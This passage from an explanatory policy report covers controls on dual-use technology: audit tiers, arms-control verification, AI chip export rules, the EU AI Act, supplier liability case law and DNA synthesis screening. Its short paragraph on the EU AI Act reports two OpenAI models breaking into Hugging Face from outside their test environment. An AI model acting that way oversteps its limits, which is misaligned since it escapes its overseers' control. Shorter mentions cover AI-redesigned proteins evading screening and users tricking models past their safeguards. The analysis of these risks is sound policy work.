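|---|---|
| Technical risk | Dangerous agents held without justification, or without suitable containment |
| Executive oversight | No biosafety committee, poor training, no accountable senior scientist |
| Negligence | Missing safety plans, no assessment of how others could misuse the research, no vetting of staff |
| Transparency | Hidden protocols, vague aims, refusal of audits or peer review |

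Auditors would score each indicator from 1 to 4, and the average could place the whole site in one of four tiers. Tier 1 means the site is well run and open. Tier 2 means the work is probably peaceful but safety practices fall short, and Tier 3 means clear violations or concealed work. Tier 4 means strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify a formal investigation. A government could accept a poor grade more easily than a verdict of guilt, because even Tier 4 isn't an accusation of making weapons.

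Bijl and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Governments may see audits as interference or as cover for espionage, and they would have to agree on what counts as "sufficient oversight". A poor country's laboratories might score badly for lack of money. The treaty has no trained auditors, data systems or evaluation methods. The framework also covers accidents and deliberate violations together. This makes audits easier to accept and lets investigators act on dangerous carelessness, but it can blur the difference between the two and stretch limited resources.

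Averaging the scores also seems to be a weakness. Suppose a site scores 4 for technical risk, because it holds a dangerous agent that it can't justify, and 1 for everything else. Its average is 1.75, which is closest to Tier 2, the grade for work that is probably peaceful. A careless but innocent laboratory that scores 3 throughout would look much worse. A state weapons programme can have committees, training and tidy records, so the most serious indicator should probably be able to trigger an investigation by itself.

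The framework also depends on auditors knowing which sites to visit. It might reveal a suspicious programme inside a known institute, but it would do little about a hidden programme or a person working alone.

### Why treaties can limit some technologies more easily

Whether inspections are possible depends partly on the technology. To explain when arms control agreements succeed, Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) developed distinguishability and integration, the two measures that Hickey applied to foundation models. The paper tested the explanation on 24 technologies that countries have used to arm themselves.

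Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on whether the two look different, whether people develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly one can become the other. Battleships don't look like cargo ships, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the two are hard to tell apart, a country needs closer inspections to be sure its rival isn't cheating.

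Vaynman and Volpe adapt the concept of integration from the economics of general-purpose technologies. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use a technology, and they measure it by the technology's range of uses and how cheap each extra unit is. When integration is high, closer inspections reveal more secrets. An inspector who visits a drone factory to look for armed models might also learn how the company builds its power systems, or which factories to bomb in a war.

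An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that its members feel unsafe. Each combination of the two variables makes this easier or harder:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range ballistic missiles | Possible with limited inspections: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, space weapons |

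Countries have accepted intensive inspections of nuclear technology, even though its civilian and military forms are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this was possible because nuclear work mostly happens at separate sites, where an inspector learns little about the rest of a country's forces. They found almost no agreements in the dead zone, where the two forms are also hard to tell apart but inspections would reveal more. During the Cold War, for instance, the superpowers failed to limit anti-satellite weapons, which can closely resemble harmless spacecraft. A net for clearing debris could also capture a satellite.

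The two American objections to biological inspections in 2001 fit this account well, since one was about detection and the other about secrets. The chemical treaty fits less well. Chemical weapons have few military uses, but the civilian chemical industry supplies much of the economy and still accepted inspections. The schedules probably helped by focusing inspectors on a limited set of chemicals. Support from the main American chemical trade association also helped, though that is a political factor rather than a technological one.

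Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics matters and try only to isolate the effect of the technology. The pattern they find is suggestive, not conclusive, because it rests on 24 cases and they assessed both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. It is still discouraging for a treaty that would limit AI models by purpose, because Hickey judges that most foundation models belong in the dead zone.

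### Export controls by list, use and user

Arms treaties mainly bind governments. Countries also restrict what companies may sell abroad, to keep dangerous goods away from other governments and from terrorists. They use three kinds of test to decide which sales to restrict.

The simplest export control is a list of products with technical limits. Members of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods, require export licences for many fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. Brewers and vaccine makers use fermenters too, but a customs officer can check a fermenter's size. An end-use control applies to products that aren't on the list, so a seller who knows that a 10-litre fermenter is for a biological weapon still needs a licence to export it. An end-user control depends on the buyer, so a government might require a licence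 for almost anything sold to a particular institute.

American controls on AI chips combine all three. In January 2026 the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sorted chips for China by technical level. The bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, and began to consider each application on its merits. It also controls sales by user. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the licence rule covers a company wherever it operates if its parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

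Until November 2026, these companies could often rent access to chips they couldn't buy. The bureau advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore train an AI model on American chips in a country such as Malaysia, without any chip entering China.

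The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this route. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in one of the same places. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking obvious questions. Data centres and chip sellers must also investigate who owns their customers.

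"Significant" has a number attached. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values and so scores about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to roughly

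12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

of these chips. Linked data centres count together, which prevents an operator from dividing a large order among several buildings.

The rule also applies if the chips' use changes later. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and then starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

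The bureau calls this an end-use control. It fears that a foreign government could use computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation. But the test depends mainly on who the customer is and how much computing it rents. A licensing officer doesn't need to know what a program is calculating, which would be difficult to find out because the same chips can run nearly anything.

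A test like this catches many harmless uses. A Chinese company that wants to train a cancer-screening model needs the same licence as one that works for the army, although officials can consider the difference when they review the application. The test also misses many harmful uses, because it isn't aimed at fraudsters or terrorists who rent a few chips or download a finished model. The bureau formally removed a separate list entry for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The entry came from a January 2025 rule that the government never enforced.

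One exception to the licence requirement does depend on purpose. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, because the bureau considers them less of a threat. The chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, so anyone who relies on the exception has to keep checking what the customer is using them for.

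### The EU AI Act

The AI Act began as product law, which usually depends on a product's intended purpose, meaning the use that the supplier declares in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, which depend largely on what a system is for. Systems that sort job applications, score exams or decide who gets a loan are high-risk. Their suppliers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties.

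This approach suits a system built for one job. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models and suited them poorly. The same language model can rank job applicants and write bedtime stories. The high-risk duties may never apply to a developer that declares no particular purpose, while a developer that declares every purpose has to test the model for more uses than anyone can list. Wang and colleagues point out that it is clear what to test in task-specific AI, because the developers trained the system for that task. A general model's scores on standard tests are often a poor guide to how it will perform at a real task.

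Lawmakers therefore added a category, general-purpose AI models, to the final Act, which passed in 2024. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition applies however the developer puts the model on the market. All developers of these models have duties on copyright and must publish a summary of their training data. Except for developers of some open models, they must also give technical information to regulators and to companies that build on the model.

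Developers of the most capable models have further duties, because these models may create what the Act calls systemic risk. That term covers large-scale harm, actual or "reasonably foreseeable", to public health, safety, security or society. The developers must evaluate their models and try to provoke harmful behavior, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply whatever purpose the developer declares. The Act's introduction mentions intentional misuse and the possibility of models making weapons easier to develop.

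The law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of pieces of text it learned from. With invented figures of 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text, C is 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the line.

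Compute is easy to measure, but Wang and colleagues consider such technical properties poor proxies for many harms. They call rules of this kind "broad in scope, but shallow in substance" and would rather regulate uses. Evo 2, the DNA model, illustrates their concern. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters, so the same formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with less compute, but only general-purpose ones, and a model that works only with DNA may not qualify.

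Intended purpose still matters further down the supply chain. A company that turns a general system into a tool for a high-risk use, such as hiring, takes on the duties of a supplier of high-risk systems. That company is usually better placed than the original developer to state the tool's purpose, because it chose that purpose.

The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to prepare for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase from the 2021 proposal. It means use outside the intended purpose that could result from human behaviour a supplier can reasonably expect. This covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate harm, and a supplier can't satisfy the law just by writing a respectable purpose in the manual. But the definition still starts from the intended purpose. This works for an exam-scoring system but much less well for a general assistant, whose intended uses already include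 writing emails and code.

One of the Act's outright bans avoids the problem by covering effects as well as aims, so a supplier that meant well can still break it. It forbids certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

In December 2026 only part of the Act applies. The timetable below draws on the Commission's page and on 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai:

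| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
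| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers postponed the last two dates in the table when they amended the Act in 2026. As a result, the part of the law that relies most on intended purpose is not yet in force, and neither is its duty to plan for foreseeable misuse. The rules added later for general-purpose models are already binding.

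The Commission can now demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the limit for large companies. On 24 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

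Regulators still depend heavily on what developers report. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Regulators want to hear about such events quickly, even though this one was not misuse, since no person directed the models to do it. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

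## Whether the supplier of a general-purpose tool answers for misuse

Laws such as the AI Act set duties before harm occurs, while liability law applies afterwards, when a victim asks a court to make someone pay. A person who commits a crime with a general-purpose tool is responsible for it, but that person may be dead, in prison or unable to pay, so victims often sue the supplier as well. The supplier usually replies that it meant no harm and that its tool has many good uses.

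### Why other uses might excuse a harmful one

Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find it puzzling that a technology's good uses should outweigh its harmful ones. Usefulness to other people is not normally a defence. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients still owes compensation to one he injures through carelessness. Grimmelmann and Widder don't reject the appeal to good uses altogether, but they think its force depends on factors besides the technology's generality.

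The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argues that the creator of a model can't ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator could. He adds that if creators were liable anyway, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general tools. Howard would instead regulate risky applications, such as those in health care and criminal justice.

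A court could require developers to take reasonable precautions even though, as Howard notes, they cannot guarantee harmless use. Good uses matter because selling a tool that has them is weak evidence that the supplier wanted the bad uses, and because restricting the tool also takes something away from honest users. Neither reason helps a supplier that could have prevented a harm with almost no burden on anyone, as Adobe can when it blocks images of banknotes.

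### Copyright law from video recorders to internet access

American courts have worked on this question in copyright law for over a century, because each new way of copying is useful to both honest and dishonest people. Lawyers call a supplier's liability for its customers' copying contributory infringement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces the Supreme Court's cases back to a 1911 decision about a silent film of *Ben-Hur*. The film's maker pointed out that buyers could legally show it in private. The Court still held the company liable because it had advertised the film for public showings. But the Court suggested that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's illegal plans would not be enough for liability.

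In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because viewers used it to copy television programmes. Sony won by five votes to four. The Court borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods with substantial lawful uses, and held that a recorder "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because viewers could record a programme to watch later. The major sports leagues did not object to this, and the children's television host Fred Rogers testified in favour of it. The Court also considered such recording lawful without the copyright owner's permission.

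Ochoa notes that the Court worded its test in three slightly different ways, one of which requires that people widely use the product for legitimate purposes. A product that 95 percent of its users misuse could fail that version and still be "capable" of substantial lawful use.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned a product of roughly that kind. Grokster and another company gave away software that let people copy files, mostly music, from one another's computers. Napster, an earlier service, had kept a central index of the files and shut down when it couldn't comply with a court order to police them. Grokster's software had no central index, so the company couldn't control it after release. An appeals court ruled that the *Sony* rule protected Grokster and the other company.

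The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". Both companies had courted former Napster users, had made no attempt to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising as more people used the software. The Court added that the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself to make them liable. After *Grokster*, two companies could distribute identical software, equally open to misuse, and only one of them be liable, because of what it had said and planned.

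The most recent case, *Cox v. Sony*, was about an internet service. Over about two years, Sony Music and other record companies sent the provider, Cox, 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

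The Court heard the case in December 2025 and ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. The vote was nine to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Under the main opinion, which seven justices joined and FindLaw reproduces, a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no other substantial use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough to make a provider liable.

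Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as a third basis for liability. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may count as intending the shooting even without wanting it. Cox lacked such knowledge because a notice identified only a connection, which anyone in a household or coffee shop could have been using. Sotomayor warned that the majority's rule lets providers serve every known infringer "without lifting a finger" to prevent infringement.

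Ochoa prefers Sotomayor's approach and objects that the majority ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold each recorder once and could not know which buyers would misuse it. A service provider deals with its users continuously and may learn which of them are breaking the law. Trademark law has taken account of this since 1982, holding a supplier liable if it keeps supplying someone whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark.

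These rulings don't decide who pays when a user hurts someone, which is mostly a matter for state law. But the Supreme Court has also been reluctant to hold general suppliers liable for helping with violence. In 2023 it rejected a claim that Twitter and other platforms had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their services. In 2025 it rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided the dealers who supplied the country's drug cartels.

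### Intent, reasonable care and strict liability

The rule in *Cox* makes a supplier liable only for misuse that it intended or encouraged. The rule is predictable and protects useful tools from ruinous damages. But a general-purpose tool always has other substantial uses, so its supplier could never be liable under the half of the test that covers tools "tailored" to misuse. As long as the supplier avoids encouraging misuse, taking precautions would not change its liability.

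Under the broader standard of negligence, a supplier is liable for foreseeable harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Trusilo (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, similarly argues that when civilian AI ends up in wars, its developers are morally responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. In this view, developers can reduce their share of the blame by testing for military capabilities, marking their models so that others can trace them, and monitoring how people use them.

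*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which considers the makers of AI hacking tools, points out that people are normally to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had enough power to prevent it. If a harmful use emerges only later, the maker still helped to cause it but is harder to blame.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for reasonable care in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

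B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Judges rarely have actual numbers to put into the formula, but it shows why the same omission can be acceptable for one product and careless for another.

Under strict liability, the supplier pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this standard to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products. Its main advantage is that a court doesn't have to decide which precautions were reasonable. A supplier that pays for all the harm has a reason to look for those precautions itself, and it usually knows its technology better than a judge does.

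Strict liability can also discourage a useful technology, because the supplier would pay for all the harm while other people keep much of the benefit. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the maker of a general-purpose technology already invests too little because it captures only part of the benefit. Bankruptcy also limits what strict liability can do, since a company worth $10 billion loses no more from a trillion-dollar epidemic than from a $10 billion one, unless the law makes it buy insurance.

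### A knife seller, a DNA company and an AI developer

A shop that sells kitchen knives knows that a few buyers will stab someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a background check costs $5 per customer and would prevent one killing for every ten million knives sold, since most would-be killers could just take a knife from a drawer. If a court values a life at $10 million, the check prevents $1 of expected harm per knife, which is less than it costs, so skipping it isn't negligent. Selling to a customer who announced a plan to stab a neighbour would be negligent, because the danger is obvious and refusing the sale costs almost nothing. Strict liability would make knives more expensive and probably prevent few stabbings.

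Suppose a company makes DNA to order, checking an order also costs $5, and one unchecked order in a billion would lead to an epidemic costing $1 trillion. The check is worth $1,000 per order, so skipping it is clearly negligent, even though each sale is a hundred times less likely to cause harm than the sale of a knife. If intent were the only test, a company that never checked its orders could escape liability by advertising only to vaccine researchers. Strict liability fits such a dangerous product better than it fits knives, but no DNA company could pay for an epidemic.

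An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers has more power to prevent harm than a calculator maker or an internet provider such as Cox, because it can read conversations, close accounts and change the model. The developer's own model also writes the answers, whereas Cox only carried its customers' data. These differences make the comparison with either one rather weak.

But the burden in Hand's formula includes the loss to honest users whom the developer refuses and the loss of privacy when its staff read conversations, as well as the developer's expenses. Since most flagged users are innocent, a duty to report every flagged conversation to the police would probably fail the test. The test might well support a duty to have trained staff review the most alarming conversations and act on credible threats.

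If liability depends on what a supplier actually knew, a developer that never monitors its users is legally safer than one that does. Patent law partly deals with this problem by treating deliberate blindness as knowledge. Negligence law goes further because a court can also consider what the developer should have found out. A developer that lets people download its model can't monitor how they use it, so its decision to release the model is the main thing to judge.

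### Lawsuits against AI developers

American courts are now receiving many such cases. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than fifty lawsuits over harm to consumers and wrongful deaths (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). Thirty were new suits over the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI could have prevented the attack (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026).

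Other suits concern a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In one, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Another lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" to kill him (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

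OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one of the Florida suits, arguing that it couldn't have foreseen the attack and had no legal duty to alert anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. In 1976, for example, California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI's argument about foreseeability seems weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases if the company did flag the conversations, though a flag doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted that attack.

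Free speech is another defence. An essay from Middle Tennessee State University argues that the threat of damages would make AI developers suppress lawful speech along with harmful speech. Unlike a newspaper, which can check every sentence before printing it, a developer can't check everything a model might write and would have to use blunt filters. A widow suing over the Florida shooting says the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

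Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, describes further obstacles to holding a developer liable. Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, might cover some AI systems, such as one that pieces together extracts from other sources. Victims would have trouble proving that a developer knew about a particular group's plans. A developer could also argue that the user caused the harm by retraining the model or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards.

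Legislation has changed the position only a little. A California law in force since January 2026 stops developers from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to apply strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced if someone else's act contributed to the damage. The victim must still show that the product was defective, and it is unclear when a model that helped a criminal would count as defective.

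### Whether existing law is enough

Some scholars think courts can handle these cases without new laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly led to fear and then to brittle laws that protect established companies. It argues for relying instead on the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. These rules don't require anyone to predict how a technology will be used, which is an advantage when it has many uses.

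Ramakrishnan gives a more qualified defence of negligence as the standard for developing and releasing foundation models, partly because there is so little regulation in advance. An essay on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) finds current English law largely sufficient, but argues that courts should reconsider some principles of negligence and that AI companies should be liable even when a third party uses their product maliciously. So the view that existing law suffices doesn't necessarily favour developers.

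*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against relying on liability at all. It describes AI as a platform on which nearly all other activity will eventually depend, and says American policy has avoided using liability to govern what people do with such technologies for a century. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the outcome, likewise wants the law to focus on harmful uses rather than development.

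That history describes American policy fairly, but it doesn't show that the policy was right, or that it suits a supplier that can monitor how its product is used. In 2005, for instance, Congress gave gun makers immunity from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, and people still disagree about whether it should have.

Courts also have little experience applying negligence law to software. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, explains that lawyers have struggled to say what reasonable care means for software developers, and that most companies disclaim liability in the contracts their users accept. Those disclaimers matter less here because the victims of a user's crime usually never agreed to them. The lack of a standard of care is a more serious problem. Courts could develop one as they decide cases, but many lawsuits end in settlements, which compensate victims without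 establishing what reasonable care requires of other developers.

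## Controls that do not depend on knowing intent

Liability gives suppliers a reason to take precautions, but it leaves open which precautions are worth taking. Many of them work without anyone having to guess a user's purpose. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe misuse as a chain of events. Someone acquires the capabilities they need and misuses them, the misuse hurts people by some route, and society responds. Those capabilities include the tool itself, access to it, and whatever else the plan requires, so a company or government can step in at five points or more:

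| Where the control acts | Against a pathogen | Against scam emails |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Train a biological model without data on dangerous viruses | Train a language model not to imitate banks |
| Access | Offer the model only to vetted laboratories | Close the accounts of known fraudsters |
| Scarce step | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Make it harder to open a bank account under a false name |
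| Harmful act | Investigate and prosecute | Filter out the email before anyone reads it |
| Damage | Stock vaccines and prepare hospitals | Delay large transfers and refund victims |

Anyone can copy software, but someone planning harm usually also needs something harder to get. Anderljung and Hazell point out that export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and their ingredients, and put far fewer limits on information about which chemicals are poisonous. Anderljung and Hazell would apply the same priority to drug-discovery programs such as MegaSyn. A developer could offer the program only online and withhold results for very toxic molecules from users without approval, but they expect checks by chemical synthesis companies to matter more.

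### The misuse-use tradeoff

Nearly every control on misuse also gets in the way of good uses. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff, and they judge a control by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = (M / U) × (h / v)

targetedness ratio = (t / f) × (a / b)

Suppose there are M misuses with average harm h, and U legitimate uses with average value v. A control affects a share t of the misuses and, by mistake, a share f of the legitimate uses. It removes a fraction a of the harm from the misuses it affects and a fraction b of the value from the legitimate uses it affects. The harm prevented is then M × h × t × a, and the legitimate value lost is U × v × f × b. If the harm prevented is greater than the value lost, the control does more good than harm, leaving aside what it costs to run.

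Suppose, with invented numbers, that people use a language model to write a million honest marketing emails and 10,000 scam emails a year. Each honest email is worth $5 and each scam email does $200 of damage. The model's developer could train it to refuse requests that look manipulative. Email services could also filter messages on arrival, when they can see the sender, the links and how many other people got the same text.

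| | Model refuses requests | Email services filter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Scams affected | 50% | 80% |
| Honest emails affected | 30% | 1% |
| Harm or value removed from each | Half, since people can write the email themselves | All |
| Harm prevented | $500,000 | $1.6 million |
| Legitimate value lost | $750,000 | $50,000 |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 32 |

The refusals do more harm than good in this example, even more so once the filter is running. Only $400,000 of harm then remains, and the refusals would prevent $100,000 of it at nearly the same cost to honest users.

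Controls applied early to a general technology tend to block harmless uses as well as harmful ones, because whoever applies them knows little about how the technology will be used. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of the image generator DALL-E 2, which in 2023 refused to draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat". A social media company can see the finished picture, its caption and who is sharing it, so it has much more information for judging whether the use is harmful.

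An early control can still be justified. If each misuse in the example did $20,000 of damage, the same clumsy refusals would prevent $50 million of harm for the same $750,000. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are most likely to be worthwhile when later controls are too weak, when the harm is large, and when the capability can be restricted without blocking many good uses. For deadly pathogens, no later control works as well as an email filter does against scams.

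The ratio can also mislead because it ignores scale. A filter that blocked one scam a year and no honest emails would have a perfect ratio but be nearly useless. The inputs for rare disasters are mostly guesses, so the formula is better for identifying what people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

### Screening DNA orders

The best-developed control at a scarce step is screening DNA orders. Chan and colleagues describe synthesis as the step where a digital sequence, however it was designed, becomes a physical molecule. According to Epstein and colleagues, private companies were the first to act against misuse after the 2002 poliovirus experiment, and by the middle of that decade suppliers could choose to use screening software.

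Screening software compares each ordered DNA sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It mostly checks for similarity in the DNA itself or in the protein it encodes. This comparison doesn't require knowing why the customer wants the DNA.

If an order matches a sequence of concern, the supplier looks more closely at the customer. American guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that suppliers verify the legitimacy of everyone who will receive the sequence, and that all parties keep records of the transfer. Purpose therefore matters again, but only for orders that match. The supplier also has better evidence than a chatbot, because it has a delivery address and can call the customer's employer.

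Relying on sequence similarity is a weakness, because two proteins with rather different sequences can do the same job. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that some screening software failed to recognise them. They didn't make the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked. Updated versions of the software caught many more of the redesigned proteins, though not all.

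In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four updated tools on redesigned proteins split into shorter pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 DNA letters, and upgrades improved the other two. The paper still calls for new screening methods because AI design tools will keep changing.

One new method is to watermark proteins as an AI model designs them. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that does this without damaging the proteins' function. The watermark could help DNA suppliers decide which orders to trust. But a missing watermark proves little, because natural proteins don't have one, and neither do designs from models without the feature.

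Short orders are another gap in DNA screening. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a forum post, reports that a Guardian journalist bought a modified piece of smallpox DNA in 2006, and that the supplier didn't screen it because it was under 100 letters long. A new American policy sets the minimum at 50 letters. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, that Kevin Esvelt of MIT still worries that someone could get around it with shorter orders.

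### Who has to screen

As of December 2026, no country seems to have a law in force that requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. The United States has come closest by attaching conditions to research funding. It began doing this in 2024, but an executive order paused the scheme in May 2025. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, which will take full effect in October 2027.

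Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The same goes for benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists what a supplier must do to qualify:

- run every order of 50 or more letters through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
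- check who its customers are
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities
- keep records for at least eight years

Benchtop synthesisers must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from some limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the earlier scheme relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance.

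The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies and individuals that take no federal money. It also leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to replace but don't have to. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford questioned whether NIST will get the money to do all this work in time.

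Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Many suppliers want such a law because those that screen compete with rivals that save money by not screening. "Companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them," a DNA company executive writes in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, but adds that DNA suppliers do. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA companies signed it too, so the support did not come only from AI companies, which have an obvious interest in controls that fall on another industry.

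Britain has screening guidance for all suppliers and users, and in August 2026 its ministers were considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States.

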